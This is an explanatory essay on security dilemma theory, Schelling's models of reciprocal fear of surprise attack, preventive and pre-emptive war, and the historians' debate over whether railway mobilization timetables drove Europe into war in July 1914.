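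*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance more narrowly, as the ratio of what an attacker would have to spend on forces to take territory to what the defender has spent on its own. If the defender's forces cost 100 million dollars and an attacker would need to spend 300 million to defeat them, the ratio is three to one in favour of defence. Analysts can estimate this ratio before a war, but critics object that it does not separate the balance from power and military skill. In the German victory over France in 1940, for example, tanks led the breakthrough, but Jervis cites the strategist Bernard Brodie's judgement that a well-placed French armoured reserve could have turned it into a disaster for the Germans. It is therefore hard to say how much of the result was due to tanks and how much to the generals' decisions.

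Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, tested the theory on railways, improved artillery and small arms, the tank and nuclear weapons. He challenged the usual view that inventions that make armies more mobile help attackers and those that add firepower help defenders. He concluded that, although technology occasionally favours one side, leaders' perceptions of the balance "have little effect on the likelihood of war". Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, tested the theory against three and a half centuries of wars, and Lynn-Jones lists the study among those that found against it. At a conference at Harvard in September 2000, the political scientist Dan Reiter argued that the theory should be abandoned.

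Lynn-Jones found many of the standard criticisms unpersuasive, but recommended that scholars stop looking for a single balance. The balance between two neighbours may differ from the balance across a region or the whole world, and a theory about arms races need not use the same measure as a theory about first strikes. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, similarly judges weapons in their geographical setting. Water hampers an invading army more than open plains do, so the same tanks may give an attacker an advantage on one border but not on another.

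*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024), by Daniel Bressler, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, also challenges the assumption that a stronger offence is always worse. In its model, states become worse off as offence gains the advantage, but better off again as it gains still more. Jervis had already pointed to one case in which overwhelming offensive power can have a calming effect. No defence can stop a large nuclear attack, but the threat of retaliation protects both sides about as well as a strong defence would.

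These criticisms weaken predictions about when wars will happen most. The simpler claim, that one state's precautions can frighten another, does not depend on anyone's ability to measure the balance between attack and defence. Jervis's comparison of the two world wars gives it some support. Before 1914, governments expected attack to succeed, and they armed quickly and looked for permanent allies. After 1918, Britain and France expected defence to dominate and were more relaxed about their security. War still came in 1939, because Germany was not content with the status quo.

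### What if one side really is aggressive?

Jervis had earlier distinguished two models of how wars begin, which recommend opposite policies. In the spiral model, both states want only to be safe, but each mistakes the other's precautions for hostility, and threats make matters worse. The remedy is to reassure the other side and make concessions. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) identifies the security dilemma as the rational foundation of this model, since fear can drive the spiral even if both states reason well. In the deterrence model, one state is an aggressor that attacks when it doubts its opponents' strength or will. Concessions encourage it, so the remedy is to be strong and firm.

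A government that applies the wrong model can do great harm. Jervis gives an example from 1949, when Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, defended the treaty that created NATO, the Western military alliance, before a Senate committee. Acheson suggested that any nation that felt threatened by the treaty should remember the biblical saying that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". By that reasoning, a frightened Soviet government could not object without appearing guilty.

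In the 1930s Britain made the opposite mistake. Many people there believed that skilful conciliation could have prevented the First World War, so they were inclined to see Hitler as having limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis writes that the resulting policy would have been well suited to a Germany content with the status quo, but that it "helped destroy Europe". France had been more suspicious of Germany all along, and this may have caused avoidable hostility in the 1920s.

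Randall Schweller thought security dilemma theory had come to neglect states like Hitler's Germany. Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) was subtitled "Bringing the Revisionist State Back In", where a revisionist state is one that wants to change the existing order. In *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996), Schweller argued that if every state wanted only security, and all of them knew it, none would have a reason to arm. The dilemma therefore depends on the possibility of an aggressor. If the aggressor is real, the states that arm against it have understood their situation correctly, and greed explains the war better than fear does.

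Defenders of the theory can answer, as structuralists answered Wendt, that a possible aggressor is enough to make peaceful states arm. In the stag hunt above, a state arms if it sees at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will, so two peaceful states can end up in an arms race because each has some doubt about the other. Schweller's argument is much stronger for 1939, when Germany wanted conquest, than for relations between states whose intentions are unclear.

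It can also be hard to tell from a state's actions whether it is driven by greed or fear. A historian quoted by Jervis says that in 1799 the French government wanted only to keep the gains of the Revolution, but believed it could do so only by attacking. France therefore threatened its neighbours even though its aim was defensive. Rendall (2022) describes how realists disagree about why later aggressors expanded. Defensive realists, who think conquest seldom makes a state safer, often blame domestic politics or misguided ideas. Offensive realists think expansion often does increase security, and one of them, John Mearsheimer, analyses even Hitler's bid to conquer Europe in those terms.

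Jervis's two variables suggest what a government can do when it cannot tell whether its rival is aggressive or peaceful. If defence is easier than attack and can be told apart from it, the government can build enough to stop an aggressor without frightening a peaceful neighbour. If attack is easier and the two look the same, any measure that would deter an aggressor also threatens a peaceful state, so the government has to guess which kind of rival it faces.

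## When does the fear of being struck first cause war?

A government that has to guess its rival's intentions also has to guess what the rival thinks of it. Thomas Schelling's example is a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both may want the burglar just to leave. But the burglar may expect the householder to shoot, and so shoot first. Or the burglar may only suspect that the householder expects *him* to shoot, which is just as dangerous.

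Schelling (1958) opened *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* with the scene. He wrote the paper for RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, at a time when American and Soviet bombers could destroy each other on the ground. In it he asked whether a temptation too small to make either side attack could grow as each side worried about the other's worries. He called this possible growth a "multiplier", and asked whether it could trap two rational players who both understood their predicament. The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

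### When is striking better than waiting?

In a simplified case, with numbers chosen only for illustration, each side loses nothing if peace holds. It loses something in every other outcome, and it loses most if it waits and is struck first.

| | The rival waits | The rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **This state waits** | 0 | *c* = 100 |
| **This state strikes** | *a* = 20 | *b* = 60 |

If the chance that the rival will attack is *p*, a government expects to lose *pc* by waiting and (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb* by striking. Striking therefore has the smaller expected loss when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *c* − *b*), which is one-third with these numbers. A government that puts the chance of attack at 40 per cent expects to lose 40 by waiting and 36 by striking, so it will strike, even though it would most like peace and thinks the rival will probably not attack.

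The formula compares the losses from two mistakes. A state loses *a* if it attacks a rival that would have waited, and an extra *c* − *b* if it waits and the rival attacks. Schelling's threshold, which he gives in a footnote, is a ratio of the same two losses. The same comparison applies in the stag hunt, so a state in that game also arms when it sees a one-in-three chance that its rival will.

Now suppose the state hides its missiles or buries them in concrete, so that being struck first costs 65 instead of 100. The threshold rises from one-third to 0.8, so the government does better to wait even if it thinks an attack is 70 percent likely. In terms of the formula, crisis stability means both sides have a threshold close to 1.

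If the rival's forces can also survive a first strike, attacking the rival by mistake brings heavier retaliation. Raising *a* from 20 to 50 lifts the threshold from 0.8 to about 0.91. A government therefore has a selfish reason to want its enemy's weapons to be safe from attack.

Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, explains that the size of the incentive to move first depends on how secretly a state can mobilize or attack, how far a secret move would shift the ratio of forces in its favour, and how much valuable territory the new ratio would let it take or hold. If any of these is missing, the incentive disappears. For example, mobilizing in secret helps little if the enemy can catch up before the fighting starts, and a better ratio of forces helps little if no army can cross the frontier.

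Van Evera adds that the incentive harms diplomacy before anyone acts on it. Governments that fear a first strike conceal their plans, and even their demands and grievances, to avoid provoking one. Their rivals then have less chance to settle the quarrel or to see that a crisis is coming.

### Can fear feed on itself?

Schelling first tried giving each step in the burglar's reasoning its own probability: that the householder wants to shoot, that the householder thinks the burglar wants to shoot, and so on without end. He gave this up because no rule generated the series, so each new probability was just another guess.

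He then gave each player a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, for example through irrationality or by accident. Both players know both chances. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side and mutual attack 0, while a successful surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim. If each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking wrongly, holding back is worth 0.64 to each and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. If each has an 80 per cent chance, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack.

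Schelling also tried a lopsided case, in which one side had an 80 per cent chance of attacking irrationally and the other had a 20 per cent chance. The erratic side would rather wait. But the steadier side attacks because waiting is too risky, and the erratic side, knowing this, attacks as well.

The probabilities of attack did not reinforce each other in any of these cases. If one player's basic chance of attacking was high enough to make the other strike, both struck for certain. Otherwise, neither had any reason to fear that the other would attack out of fear. So if the householder and the burglar both know that neither is likely enough to shoot simply because he wants to, neither has to worry about what the other suspects.

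The result depends heavily on what the players know. Schelling made both figures public because otherwise each player would have to guess the other's figure, then the other's guess, and the endless series would return. Governments in a crisis seldom know how likely the other side is to blunder. Schelling also assumed that players who both see peace as their best outcome will choose it, but admitted that this was doubtful if peace was only slightly better than a successful surprise.

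The multiplier did appear when Schelling let fear change behaviour by degrees. A nervous householder becomes a little more likely to shoot, which frightens the burglar, which makes the householder more nervous still. The householder's reaction is more physiological than reasoned, but a committee can behave in a similar way even if its members stay calm. If members of a cabinet have different thresholds for voting to attack, and chance decides who attends, the probability of a vote for war rises smoothly with the danger.

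He used warning systems to build a version with fully rational players. A radar operator can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber. With a given system, a government can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. When it thinks an attack is more likely, it sensibly acts on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack because of a false alarm. Its rival is then in more danger and does the same.

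How far this goes depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose, again only for illustration, that each government adds half a percentage point to its own risk of a false-alarm attack for every point its rival adds. If a fault in one side's radar adds one point, that side's risk ends up about 1.33 points higher and the other's about 0.67 points higher. If each government instead adds 1.2 points for every point, the process has no natural end. A rival's higher alert can also have a calming effect, because the rival is harder to surprise and attacking it by mistake would have worse consequences.

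The historian Benjamin Wilson traces this way of thinking to Keynesian economics. Schelling, now famous as a game theorist, trained in the late 1940s in modelling national economies in the tradition of John Maynard Keynes. In a Keynesian model, a person who receives an extra dollar spends part of it, which becomes income for someone else, who spends part of that in turn. If people spend 80 cents of every extra dollar, one dollar of new spending eventually adds five dollars to national income. An economy is stable if this process settles down after a disturbance. According to Wilson, Schelling used the same technique to model two frightened governments adjusting to each other, and other strategists soon used "stability" to justify the weapons policies they already preferred.

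The term's origin in economics matters because a stable equilibrium, in the economist's sense, need not be a good one. In Schelling's warning model, the two governments can settle at a steady level of alarm that is worse for both than a lower one. Strategists came to use "stability" to mean that war was unlikely. Gavin (2026) reports in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that the term has never had an agreed definition, although analysts now apply it to cyber weapons and AI as well as to nuclear forces.

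### How could rivals make a crisis safer?

Schelling's two governments would both gain by agreeing to wait for stronger evidence before they launch. But neither can check that the other is complying, because how long a commander will wait depends on instructions and nerve, which outsiders cannot observe. If one side breaks the agreement, the result may be a war, after which there would be no legal remedy.

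Schelling therefore recommended changes that the other side can see. Each government could improve its warning system to make fewer errors of both kinds, and the richer one might pay for its rival's. Each could also give up the ability to attack by surprise. He compared the governments to two distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it, because otherwise they can't do business.

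In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "open skies", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. To Schelling, the interesting part was that a country might want its enemy to see its forces, because a government that plans no attack gains by proving it. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960), he compared the stand-off between two retaliatory forces to an exchange of hostages. A missile gives its owner a reason to fire first if it can destroy other missiles, but not if it can destroy only cities.

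In his most surprising example, a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter its enemy, and each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying the one it is aimed at. If the country has 200 missiles, the enemy needs just over 200 to bring it below 100. If it has 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. A treaty that allowed both sides 800 missiles would then be safer than one that allowed them 200, because a side that cheated would have to hide far more missiles to gain anything. This arithmetic assumes one warhead per missile, so the argument weakened once missiles could carry several.

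### What if a first strike would pay?

All these models assume that peace is better than even a successful surprise attack. *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* (Field 2014) reports that John von Neumann, who helped to found game theory, saw the confrontation with the Soviet Union as a prisoner's dilemma and concluded that the United States should attack at once. In a prisoner's dilemma, striking a peaceful rival is better than peace, so *a* in the table above becomes negative. The threshold then falls below zero, and a rational government strikes however much it trusts the other side.

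Support for striking first went well beyond von Neumann. Presidents Truman and Eisenhower both considered it seriously, though neither would approve an unprovoked nuclear attack. Field notes that advocates of striking first could argue either that a stronger country should crush its enemy while it can, or that a weaker one must use its weapons before it loses them.

Field thinks von Neumann's case for striking first was sound for selfish, rational players, and that deterrence worked because real people are not like that. The first claim goes too far. Field requires only some possibility of destroying the enemy's weapons or its will to retaliate, but if the attacker is still very likely to lose its own cities, a first strike is worse than peace and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. The argument is stronger on the will to retaliate. A purely selfish government that has already lost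 its cities gains nothing by destroying the attacker's, so its threat to do so may depend on anger or duty.

### Attacking from fear of tomorrow and fear of next year

Preventive war, pre-emption and a first strike are all the same move in Field's version of the prisoner's dilemma, but governments make it for different reasons. A government starts a pre-emptive war because it believes the other side is about to attack. It starts a preventive war because it fears a worse balance of power later, even if it doesn't believe an attack is imminent. In a preventive war, as Jack Levy puts it, "the primary issue is power", and the particular quarrel is secondary.

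The label "preventive war" can be hard to apply. Vasquez notes in *Was the first world war a preventive war?* that some scholars call a war preventive if anyone in the attacking state had this motive, and others only if that motive was the main cause.

James Fearon gave the two kinds of war a common explanation in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He argued that because war destroys things, there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. One reason they may miss it is that each side has private information about its strength and an incentive to bluff. Another is what Fearon calls a commitment problem, in which a settlement exists but at least one side would have an incentive to break it, and under anarchy nobody can make it keep its word.

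Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each would suffer losses worth 15 in a war, and each has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 35 from war, so both prefer any division that gives them more than that. If the side that strikes first wins 60 per cent of the time, each can expect 45 from attacking first, and only divisions that give each side between 45 and 55 will satisfy both. If striking first raises the chance of winning to 70 per cent, each can expect 55 from attacking first, and no division of 100 gives both that much. They would still be better off splitting the territory than attacking each other at the same moment, but neither can trust the other not to attack first. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight but have no sheriff to keep the peace.

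Preventive war can occur even when neither side gains an advantage by striking first. Suppose that the territory yields 100 this year and 100 next year, and that a war now would settle both years. The declining state would win 70 per cent of the time this year but only 30 per cent next year. Fighting now is worth 140 to it, minus 15 in losses from the war, or 125. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most 100 this year. Next year its stronger neighbour need offer it only 15, because a war would then be worth 30 − 15 to it. Peace is therefore worth at most 115, so the declining state fights even if its neighbour offers everything this year. Adding a binding promise of 40 next year would leave both better off than war, but the neighbour will have no reason to keep the promise once it has grown stronger.

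Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, lies behind both cases. A state that passes up the chance to strike first may lose much of its power within hours, while a declining state loses it over years. Basing missiles in submarines and concrete silos can remove the advantage of striking first, but it does little for a state that fears what its neighbour will demand in ten years, unless it also guarantees that the state can still defend itself then.

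### How often do states pre-empt?

The fear of being struck first very rarely causes war, according to Dan Reiter. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), he looked at the wars between states since 1816 and found only three that were pre-emptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

Fearon's framework suggests one reason for this. Pre-emption makes a settlement impossible only when the advantage of striking first exceeds the combined costs of war, and Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* notes that it seldom does. Smaller advantages still reduce the number of settlements that both sides would accept, so a government that misjudges its rival's strength is less likely to reach one.

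Reiter also stressed the political penalty for attacking first. On 6 October 1973 Israel's leaders knew that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. The prime minister, Golda Meir, refused to let the air force strike first, largely because she feared losing American support. This penalty applies whether or not the rival was going to attack, so it adds to both *a* and *b* in the formula. A penalty of 20 would double the threshold in the first example from one-third to two-thirds.

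Gavin goes further and says there is little historical evidence for accidental wars and surprise attacks. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 surprised the American navy, but the Roosevelt administration had been demanding that Japan give up its conquests, and both governments understood that war was likely. Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941 came after months of warning signs. Gavin also says that Schelling and his colleagues misread 1914, which most historians now see as the result of deliberate political choices.

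Reiter's count and Gavin's cases are good evidence that the advantage of striking first rarely starts a war without a serious political quarrel, but weaker evidence that the advantage is harmless. A count of wars leaves out crises that ended peacefully after one side came close to attacking, and it gives the First World War the same weight as much smaller wars. Hardly any of the wars since 1816 involved two states that could each destroy the other's main forces within an hour, the situation that worried Schelling.

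### Should anyone use the risk on purpose?

Schelling also thought that a government could exploit the danger of unwanted war. In a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* on "the threat that leaves something to chance", he argued that no government fully controls what it will do in a crisis. Officials act on incomplete evidence, the outcome may depend on who is present, and alarms can be false. Even a limited war therefore carries some risk of a general one, and that risk may make an enemy back down. A government can credibly threaten to run this risk even when no one would believe that it would start a nuclear war deliberately.

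Schelling applied the idea to Berlin in July 1961. West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, and the United States and its allies could not defend it with conventional forces. In a memorandum that President Kennedy read that month, Schelling advised that if the United States used nuclear weapons at all, it should plan for "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining". He argued that the number of targets destroyed mattered less than what Soviet leaders would learn from the explosions about the risk of continuing. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, noted that the paper had made a "deep impression" on the president.

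Gavin finds this hard to reconcile with Schelling's aim of making nuclear forces safe from surprise attack, and quotes Jervis, who had noticed the same tension. On arms control, Schelling worried about wars nobody wanted and recommended reassurance, but on deterrence he warned that a state must not look ready to back down. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official at the time, objected years later that the memorandum did not consider how the Soviets would reply. If the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans twelve, until one side decided it was better to take the advantage of a full first strike.

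Nitze's objection can be restated using the threshold. A demonstration shot is meant to frighten the enemy, so it raises the enemy's estimate of *p*. If that estimate goes from 0.1 to 0.4 and the enemy's threshold is 0.8, the enemy still does better to wait, and there is time to bargain. If the threshold is one-third, the same shot gives the enemy a reason to launch everything. Schelling's two kinds of advice are therefore compatible when both sides' forces can survive an attack, and dangerous when either side's cannot. In 1961 the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory, and they stood in the open.

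## Did railway timetables drag Europe into war in July 1914?

Schelling compared the bombers of the 1950s to the armies of 1914. In a passage that Isegoria reproduces, he describes bombers that take off on a warning, have to turn back, and land short of fuel with tired crews, less ready for war than before they left. He thought railway mobilization had worked in much the same way, because it was efficient only if nobody tried to stop it. Whether mobilization pushed Europe into war depends on who ordered what, and on which day.

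### From Sarajevo to the declarations of war

For more than three weeks after Princip shot Franz Ferdinand, most of the argument took place in private. Gavin, in *Crisis Instability and Preemption* (2017), describes a long debate inside Austria-Hungary in which Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the chief of the general staff, wanted to crush Serbia and István Tisza, the Hungarian prime minister, wanted to avoid war. With German support assured, the government settled on an ultimatum so harsh that any sovereign state would have struggled to accept it.

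| Date in 1914 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 June | Princip shoots Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo. |
| 5–6 July | Germany promises Austria-Hungary its support. |
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary gives Serbia an ultimatum, with 48 hours to answer. |
| 24–25 July | Russia's ministers resolve to stand by Serbia and approve military preparations short of mobilization. |
| 25 July | Serbia accepts most of the demands. Austria-Hungary breaks off relations and orders part of its army to mobilize against Serbia. |
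| 26 July | Russia's preparations begin. |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia. |
| 29 July | Austro-Hungarian guns bombard Belgrade. Russia orders partial mobilization, against Austria-Hungary only. |
| 30 July | Russia orders general mobilization, to start the next day. |
| 31 July | Austria-Hungary orders general mobilization. Germany declares an "imminent danger of war" and gives Russia until noon the next day to stop. |
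| 1 August | France and Germany order general mobilization in the afternoon. Germany declares war on Russia in the evening. |
| 2 August | German mobilization starts. German troops enter Luxembourg, and Germany demands passage through Belgium. |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France. |
| 4 August | German troops invade Belgium, and Britain declares war on Germany. |

The Russian preparations of 26 July would make a later mobilization faster, though they did not call up the whole reserve. In an essay for *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), the American historian Marc Trachtenberg takes Russia's attempt to keep the preparations secret as a sign that its leaders knew how Germany might react. A Russian military document of November 1912 had recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to lull the enemy while preparations went ahead. On 29 July Sergei Sazonov,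 the Russian foreign minister, falsely assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany.

German intelligence found out anyway. On 28 or 29 July Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, sent a memorandum to the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg. Moltke (1914), in *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, warned that Germany's neighbours would soon be able to mobilize faster than Germany could. He wrote that the military situation was getting worse by the day and that the result could be calamitous.

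On 29 July Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilization, then cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the German emperor, Wilhelm II, and allowed only partial mobilization. The following afternoon Sazonov argued that Russia had to be fully armed and enter any war on the best possible terms. Nicholas did not want to be responsible for sending so many men to their deaths, but he agreed to general mobilization.

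False news added to the confusion. *On This Day* reprints a British wartime chronology recording that the Berlin newspaper *Lokal-Anzeiger* announced German mobilization on 30 July, two days early. The chronology suggests that German officials delayed their denial long enough for the Russian ambassador to wire the story home, though its British compilers were not neutral.

### How did a country mobilize by rail?

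After a mobilization order, reservists reported to their depots, where they collected uniforms, rifles and horses, and each unit grew to its wartime size. The railways then carried the units to the areas near the frontier from which they would fight.

The second stage was harder to plan. France alone needed between five and eight thousand trains, according to HuffPost's *The lamps are going out all over Europe*, and the army took over the whole network from its civilian users. Germany had about forty army corps, and each filled some 140 trains. A double line carrying sixty trains a day would have taken more than two days to deliver one corps. The general staff therefore had to give each corps its own route and hours, and bring the empty wagons back in time for the next load. German planners redid this work for each planning year, which ran from April to March. Derrick mentions that Germany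 also built very long platforms in quiet villages near the French and Belgian borders, so that whole trainloads of soldiers could get off there.

If the trains stopped halfway, some units would be at the frontier without their guns, while others would still be at home with their wagons in the wrong place. Schelling compared this to suspending service at Grand Central station in New York during rush hour.

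Partial mobilization was difficult for a related reason. Russian planners had prepared for a war against Germany and Austria-Hungary together. Turner, in *Russian Mobilization 1914*, explains that their initial plan put four armies against the Austrians in Galicia, a province in what is now Poland and Ukraine, and two more around Vilna and Warsaw, nearer Germany. The Warsaw military district bordered both enemies, so mobilizing it would make Germany feel threatened, but leaving it out would expose part of the frontier with Austria-Hungary.

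A conversation in *Russian Mobilization* gives the Russian reasoning firsthand. Someone asks whether the government could order only partial mobilization for the moment, and is told that a council of senior officers has just rejected the idea. The reason given is that mobilizing only the thirteen corps meant for Austria-Hungary would disrupt general mobilization, so if Germany joined the war a day later, Russia would be unable to defend its frontiers in Poland and opposite East Prussia.

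Nobody found out how much disorder partial mobilization would have caused, because an order for general mobilization replaced it within a day. The officers who predicted the disorder also wanted general mobilization, so they had a reason to make partial mobilization sound unworkable.

According to *The First World War and the End of the Habsburg Monarchy*, Austria-Hungary had one plan for a war against Serbia alone and another for a war that included Russia. Conrad could stop or redirect trains without losing much time as long as he knew by the fifth day of mobilization which war he was fighting. So a general staff could design some choice into its schedules. This flexibility worked badly in practice, since part of the army travelled south to the Serbian front and then had to be sent back to face Russia.

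### Why did mobilization mean war for Germany?

Most governments could, at least in theory, mobilize and then keep their armies behind the frontier while diplomats talked. Germany could not do this for long, because it expected to fight France and Russia at once. Its war plan went back to Alfred von Schlieffen, Moltke's predecessor as chief of staff. Germany would send most of its army west, defeat France quickly, and then move the troops east by rail before Russia was ready. The plan relied on Russia mobilizing slowly, because if the Russian army had already assembled, Germany would have to split its forces and could not win quickly in the west.

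The plan also depended on taking Liège, a Belgian fortress city where the railways and the crossings of the river Meuse came together. Schlieffen had intended to march through the Netherlands as well as Belgium, but Moltke gave up the Dutch route, which left the northern armies a narrow gap beside Liège. German troops had to take the city in the first days of mobilization, before the Belgians could prepare it for a siege and before most of the German army had left its depots. This meant the German army could not finish mobilizing and then wait while still at peace.

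On 26 July, Moltke drafted the demand that Belgium let his troops through, according to the same history of the Habsburg Monarchy. At that point Russia had only begun its preliminary measures. The draft shows how directly the army expected to go from mobilization to invasion, but it does not prove that Moltke had decided on war, since staff officers write such papers in advance.

The civilian government knew much less. *Railroads During Mobilization* states that Chancellor Bethmann learned only on 1 August how far the mobilization plan and the first operations would limit his diplomacy. Until then he did not know how little time the army would leave him once mobilization began.

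### Could Wilhelm have turned the army round?

Late in the afternoon of 1 August, just after Wilhelm had signed the mobilization order, a telegram arrived from the German ambassador in London. It suggested that Britain might stay neutral, and keep France out of the war too, if Germany did not attack France. Wilhelm told Moltke to send the whole army east against Russia.

Moltke refused. HistoryNet quotes him as saying that sending everyone east would produce only "a disorganized mob of armed men", without supplies and unfit to fight. He said the arrangements had taken a year and could not be altered. Wilhelm answered, "Your uncle would have given me a different answer," referring to the elder Helmuth von Moltke, who had commanded the Prussian victory over France in 1870.

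The exchange is the best-known evidence for the power of timetables, but Moltke may have exaggerated. HistoryNet points out that the staff practised rerouting trains every year, and that Moltke did not ask Hermann von Staab, the officer in charge of the railways, whether the change could be made. HistoryNet also claims that a carefully prepared plan for an eastern attack existed, which is misleading because from April 1913 the general staff kept only its western deployment plan up to date. An improvised move east would have been slow and messy, although perhaps not impossible. The railways could have served an eastern plan if the staff had kept one ready.

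Wilhelm halted the troops who were about to enter Luxembourg, holding up the opening move of the plan for several hours over the protests of Moltke, his chief of staff. Late that night London made it clear that the ambassador had misunderstood, and Wilhelm told Moltke to go ahead. An eastern deployment would not have kept the peace, since Germany declared war on Russia that evening, but it might have spared Belgium and, for a time, France.

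### The case for the timetables

The idea that schedules caused the war reached a wide public in the 1960s. In *The Guns of August* (1962), an account of the war's first month, the American popular historian Barbara Tuchman wrote that heads of state were appalled when they reached the brink and tried to back away, but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward".

A.J.P. Taylor's line about railway timetables dates from an illustrated history of 1963, and he used the idea as the title of a 1969 book, *War by Timetable*. Taylor thought that no government had set out to start a general war. Statesmen threatened and bluffed, as they had in earlier crises, and expected the size of their armies to deter their opponents. When the bluffs failed, the plans for using those armies left them no way to avoid war. In a passage that Derrick quotes, Taylor says that such plans could not be improvised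 and that the wagons, once started, had to roll "remorselessly and inevitably" to their destinations.

Schelling's version in *Arms and Influence* (1966) is more careful than Taylor's because it blames incentives rather than machinery. He asks readers to imagine the great powers as islands with the same weapons, separated by a hundred miles of rough water. Each could have caught an invader's troopships at sea or fought them on the beaches. Waiting would have been safe, and even an aggressor might have preferred to goad its enemy into attacking first. On the continent, however, an army that reached the frontier early could exploit an unready opponent, so Schelling blames land borders as much as railways. Britain, an island, had no army to rush to a frontier, and its cabinet could keep debating whether to fight until the first days of August.

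A strong case for the thesis can be made even if ministers stayed in control of mobilisation. Germany's generals believed that it could hope to beat two enemies only by being faster than Russia, and that every day of Russian preparation reduced its chance of winning. Russia knew this and gained by starting early and in secret. Its officers told the tsar that mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone would leave the country defenceless, so he had to choose between full mobilisation and almost nothing. If Russia mobilised fully, Germany had to respond, and the German response included an invasion. Each government could reason sensibly at every step and still have only two or three days to settle a dispute that might have taken weeks.

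Gavin adds a second, slower source of time pressure. Russia and France planned to build more and better railways, which would have removed Germany's lead in speed within a few years. German leaders who expected a war eventually therefore had a reason to want it in 1914 rather than later, which is the logic of preventive war.

### Did the leaders know what they were doing?

Trachtenberg attacked the thesis in "The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914" (*International Security*, winter 1990/91). He argued that political leaders understood very well how closely mobilization and war were connected. The Russian government ordered general mobilization because it had come to see war as practically unavoidable, and it accepted what would follow. German leaders also knew what their own mobilization would set off. They had chosen to run a risk and had not lost control of the decision to the military.

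An episode from 1912, described in Trachtenberg's later essay, supports the claim about Russia. During a Balkan crisis that November, the war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, pressed for military measures, and the prime minister, Vladimir Kokovtsov, objected that they might well lead to war. If Russian ministers saw this risk in 1912, they had probably not forgotten it by July 1914. By then Kokovtsov had lost his post, and those who wanted a firmer policy were dominant.

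Holger Herwig, a historian of the German army, goes further in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?* (2011), calling the timetable explanation "specious" and saying it reverses cause and effect. Conrad had demanded war for years, and his government had turned him down every time. The generals in Berlin and St Petersburg also pressed for speed, but their demands had no effect until the politicians had made up their minds. In each capital, about a dozen people or fewer made the decision. Herwig notes that Nicholas and Wilhelm both said no to war in the middle of the crisis before their advisers persuaded them otherwise.

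This evidence undermines Tuchman's account, in which statesmen are dragged into war against their will. It does less harm to Schelling's, in which leaders decide for themselves but the available choices are bad, because the advisers who changed Nicholas's mind warned him of the military consequences if Russia was late.

Trachtenberg also questioned whether railway timetables had cut short a diplomatic process that would otherwise have succeeded. Diplomacy was under way by the end of July. Germany had encouraged Austria-Hungary to fight a local war because German officials thought Russia was bluffing. Then, on 29 July, Bethmann learned of Russia's partial mobilization. At three the next morning he wired Vienna that Germany must refuse to let Austria-Hungary drag it "wantonly" into a world conflagration. Also on 29 July, Sir Edward Grey told the Germans that Britain would probably enter a general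 war, but that mediation could win Austria-Hungary every possible satisfaction. On 31 July he offered to leave France and Russia to their fate if they rejected a reasonable German proposal. News of Russia's general mobilization reached Berlin before that offer could have an effect.

Trachtenberg largely accepts the argument that Russia's general mobilization cut these efforts short. But Bethmann had wired Vienna only because Russia had started to mobilize. Without the danger, neither he nor Grey would have been in such a hurry to find a settlement. Even then, nobody had worked out possible terms, and it remains unclear whether terms that preserved Serbia's independence could have satisfied Austria-Hungary.

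The same Russian military steps convinced an opponent that Russia was serious, which gave it a reason to negotiate, and that Russia was hostile, which gave it a reason to fight before the military balance got worse. Trachtenberg thinks Bethmann felt both pressures on the night of 29–30 July, and that the crisis could easily have ended differently.

The political scientists Jack Levy and Thomas Christensen debated the article with Trachtenberg in *International Security* in 1991, under the title "Mobilization and Inadvertence in the July Crisis". Much of the disagreement depends on the meaning of "inadvertence". Trachtenberg's evidence counts heavily against the view that leaders stumbled into war without understanding their own actions. It does not rule out a war that no government wanted when the crisis began, because leaders can knowingly risk a war they do not want, just as two drivers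 racing towards each other know that they may crash.

In an article in the same journal issue as Trachtenberg's, Levy took a gloomier view of the crisis. As Levy later summarized it, the probability of war was already high when the archduke died, because of the structure of power and alliances, the interests of the leaders and the domestic problems of each state. Decision-makers "had some room to maneuver, but not much", and they had less as the crisis went on. Levy and Trachtenberg agree that leaders made real choices, but they differ on how many good options were left, which bears on whether the war was inevitable.

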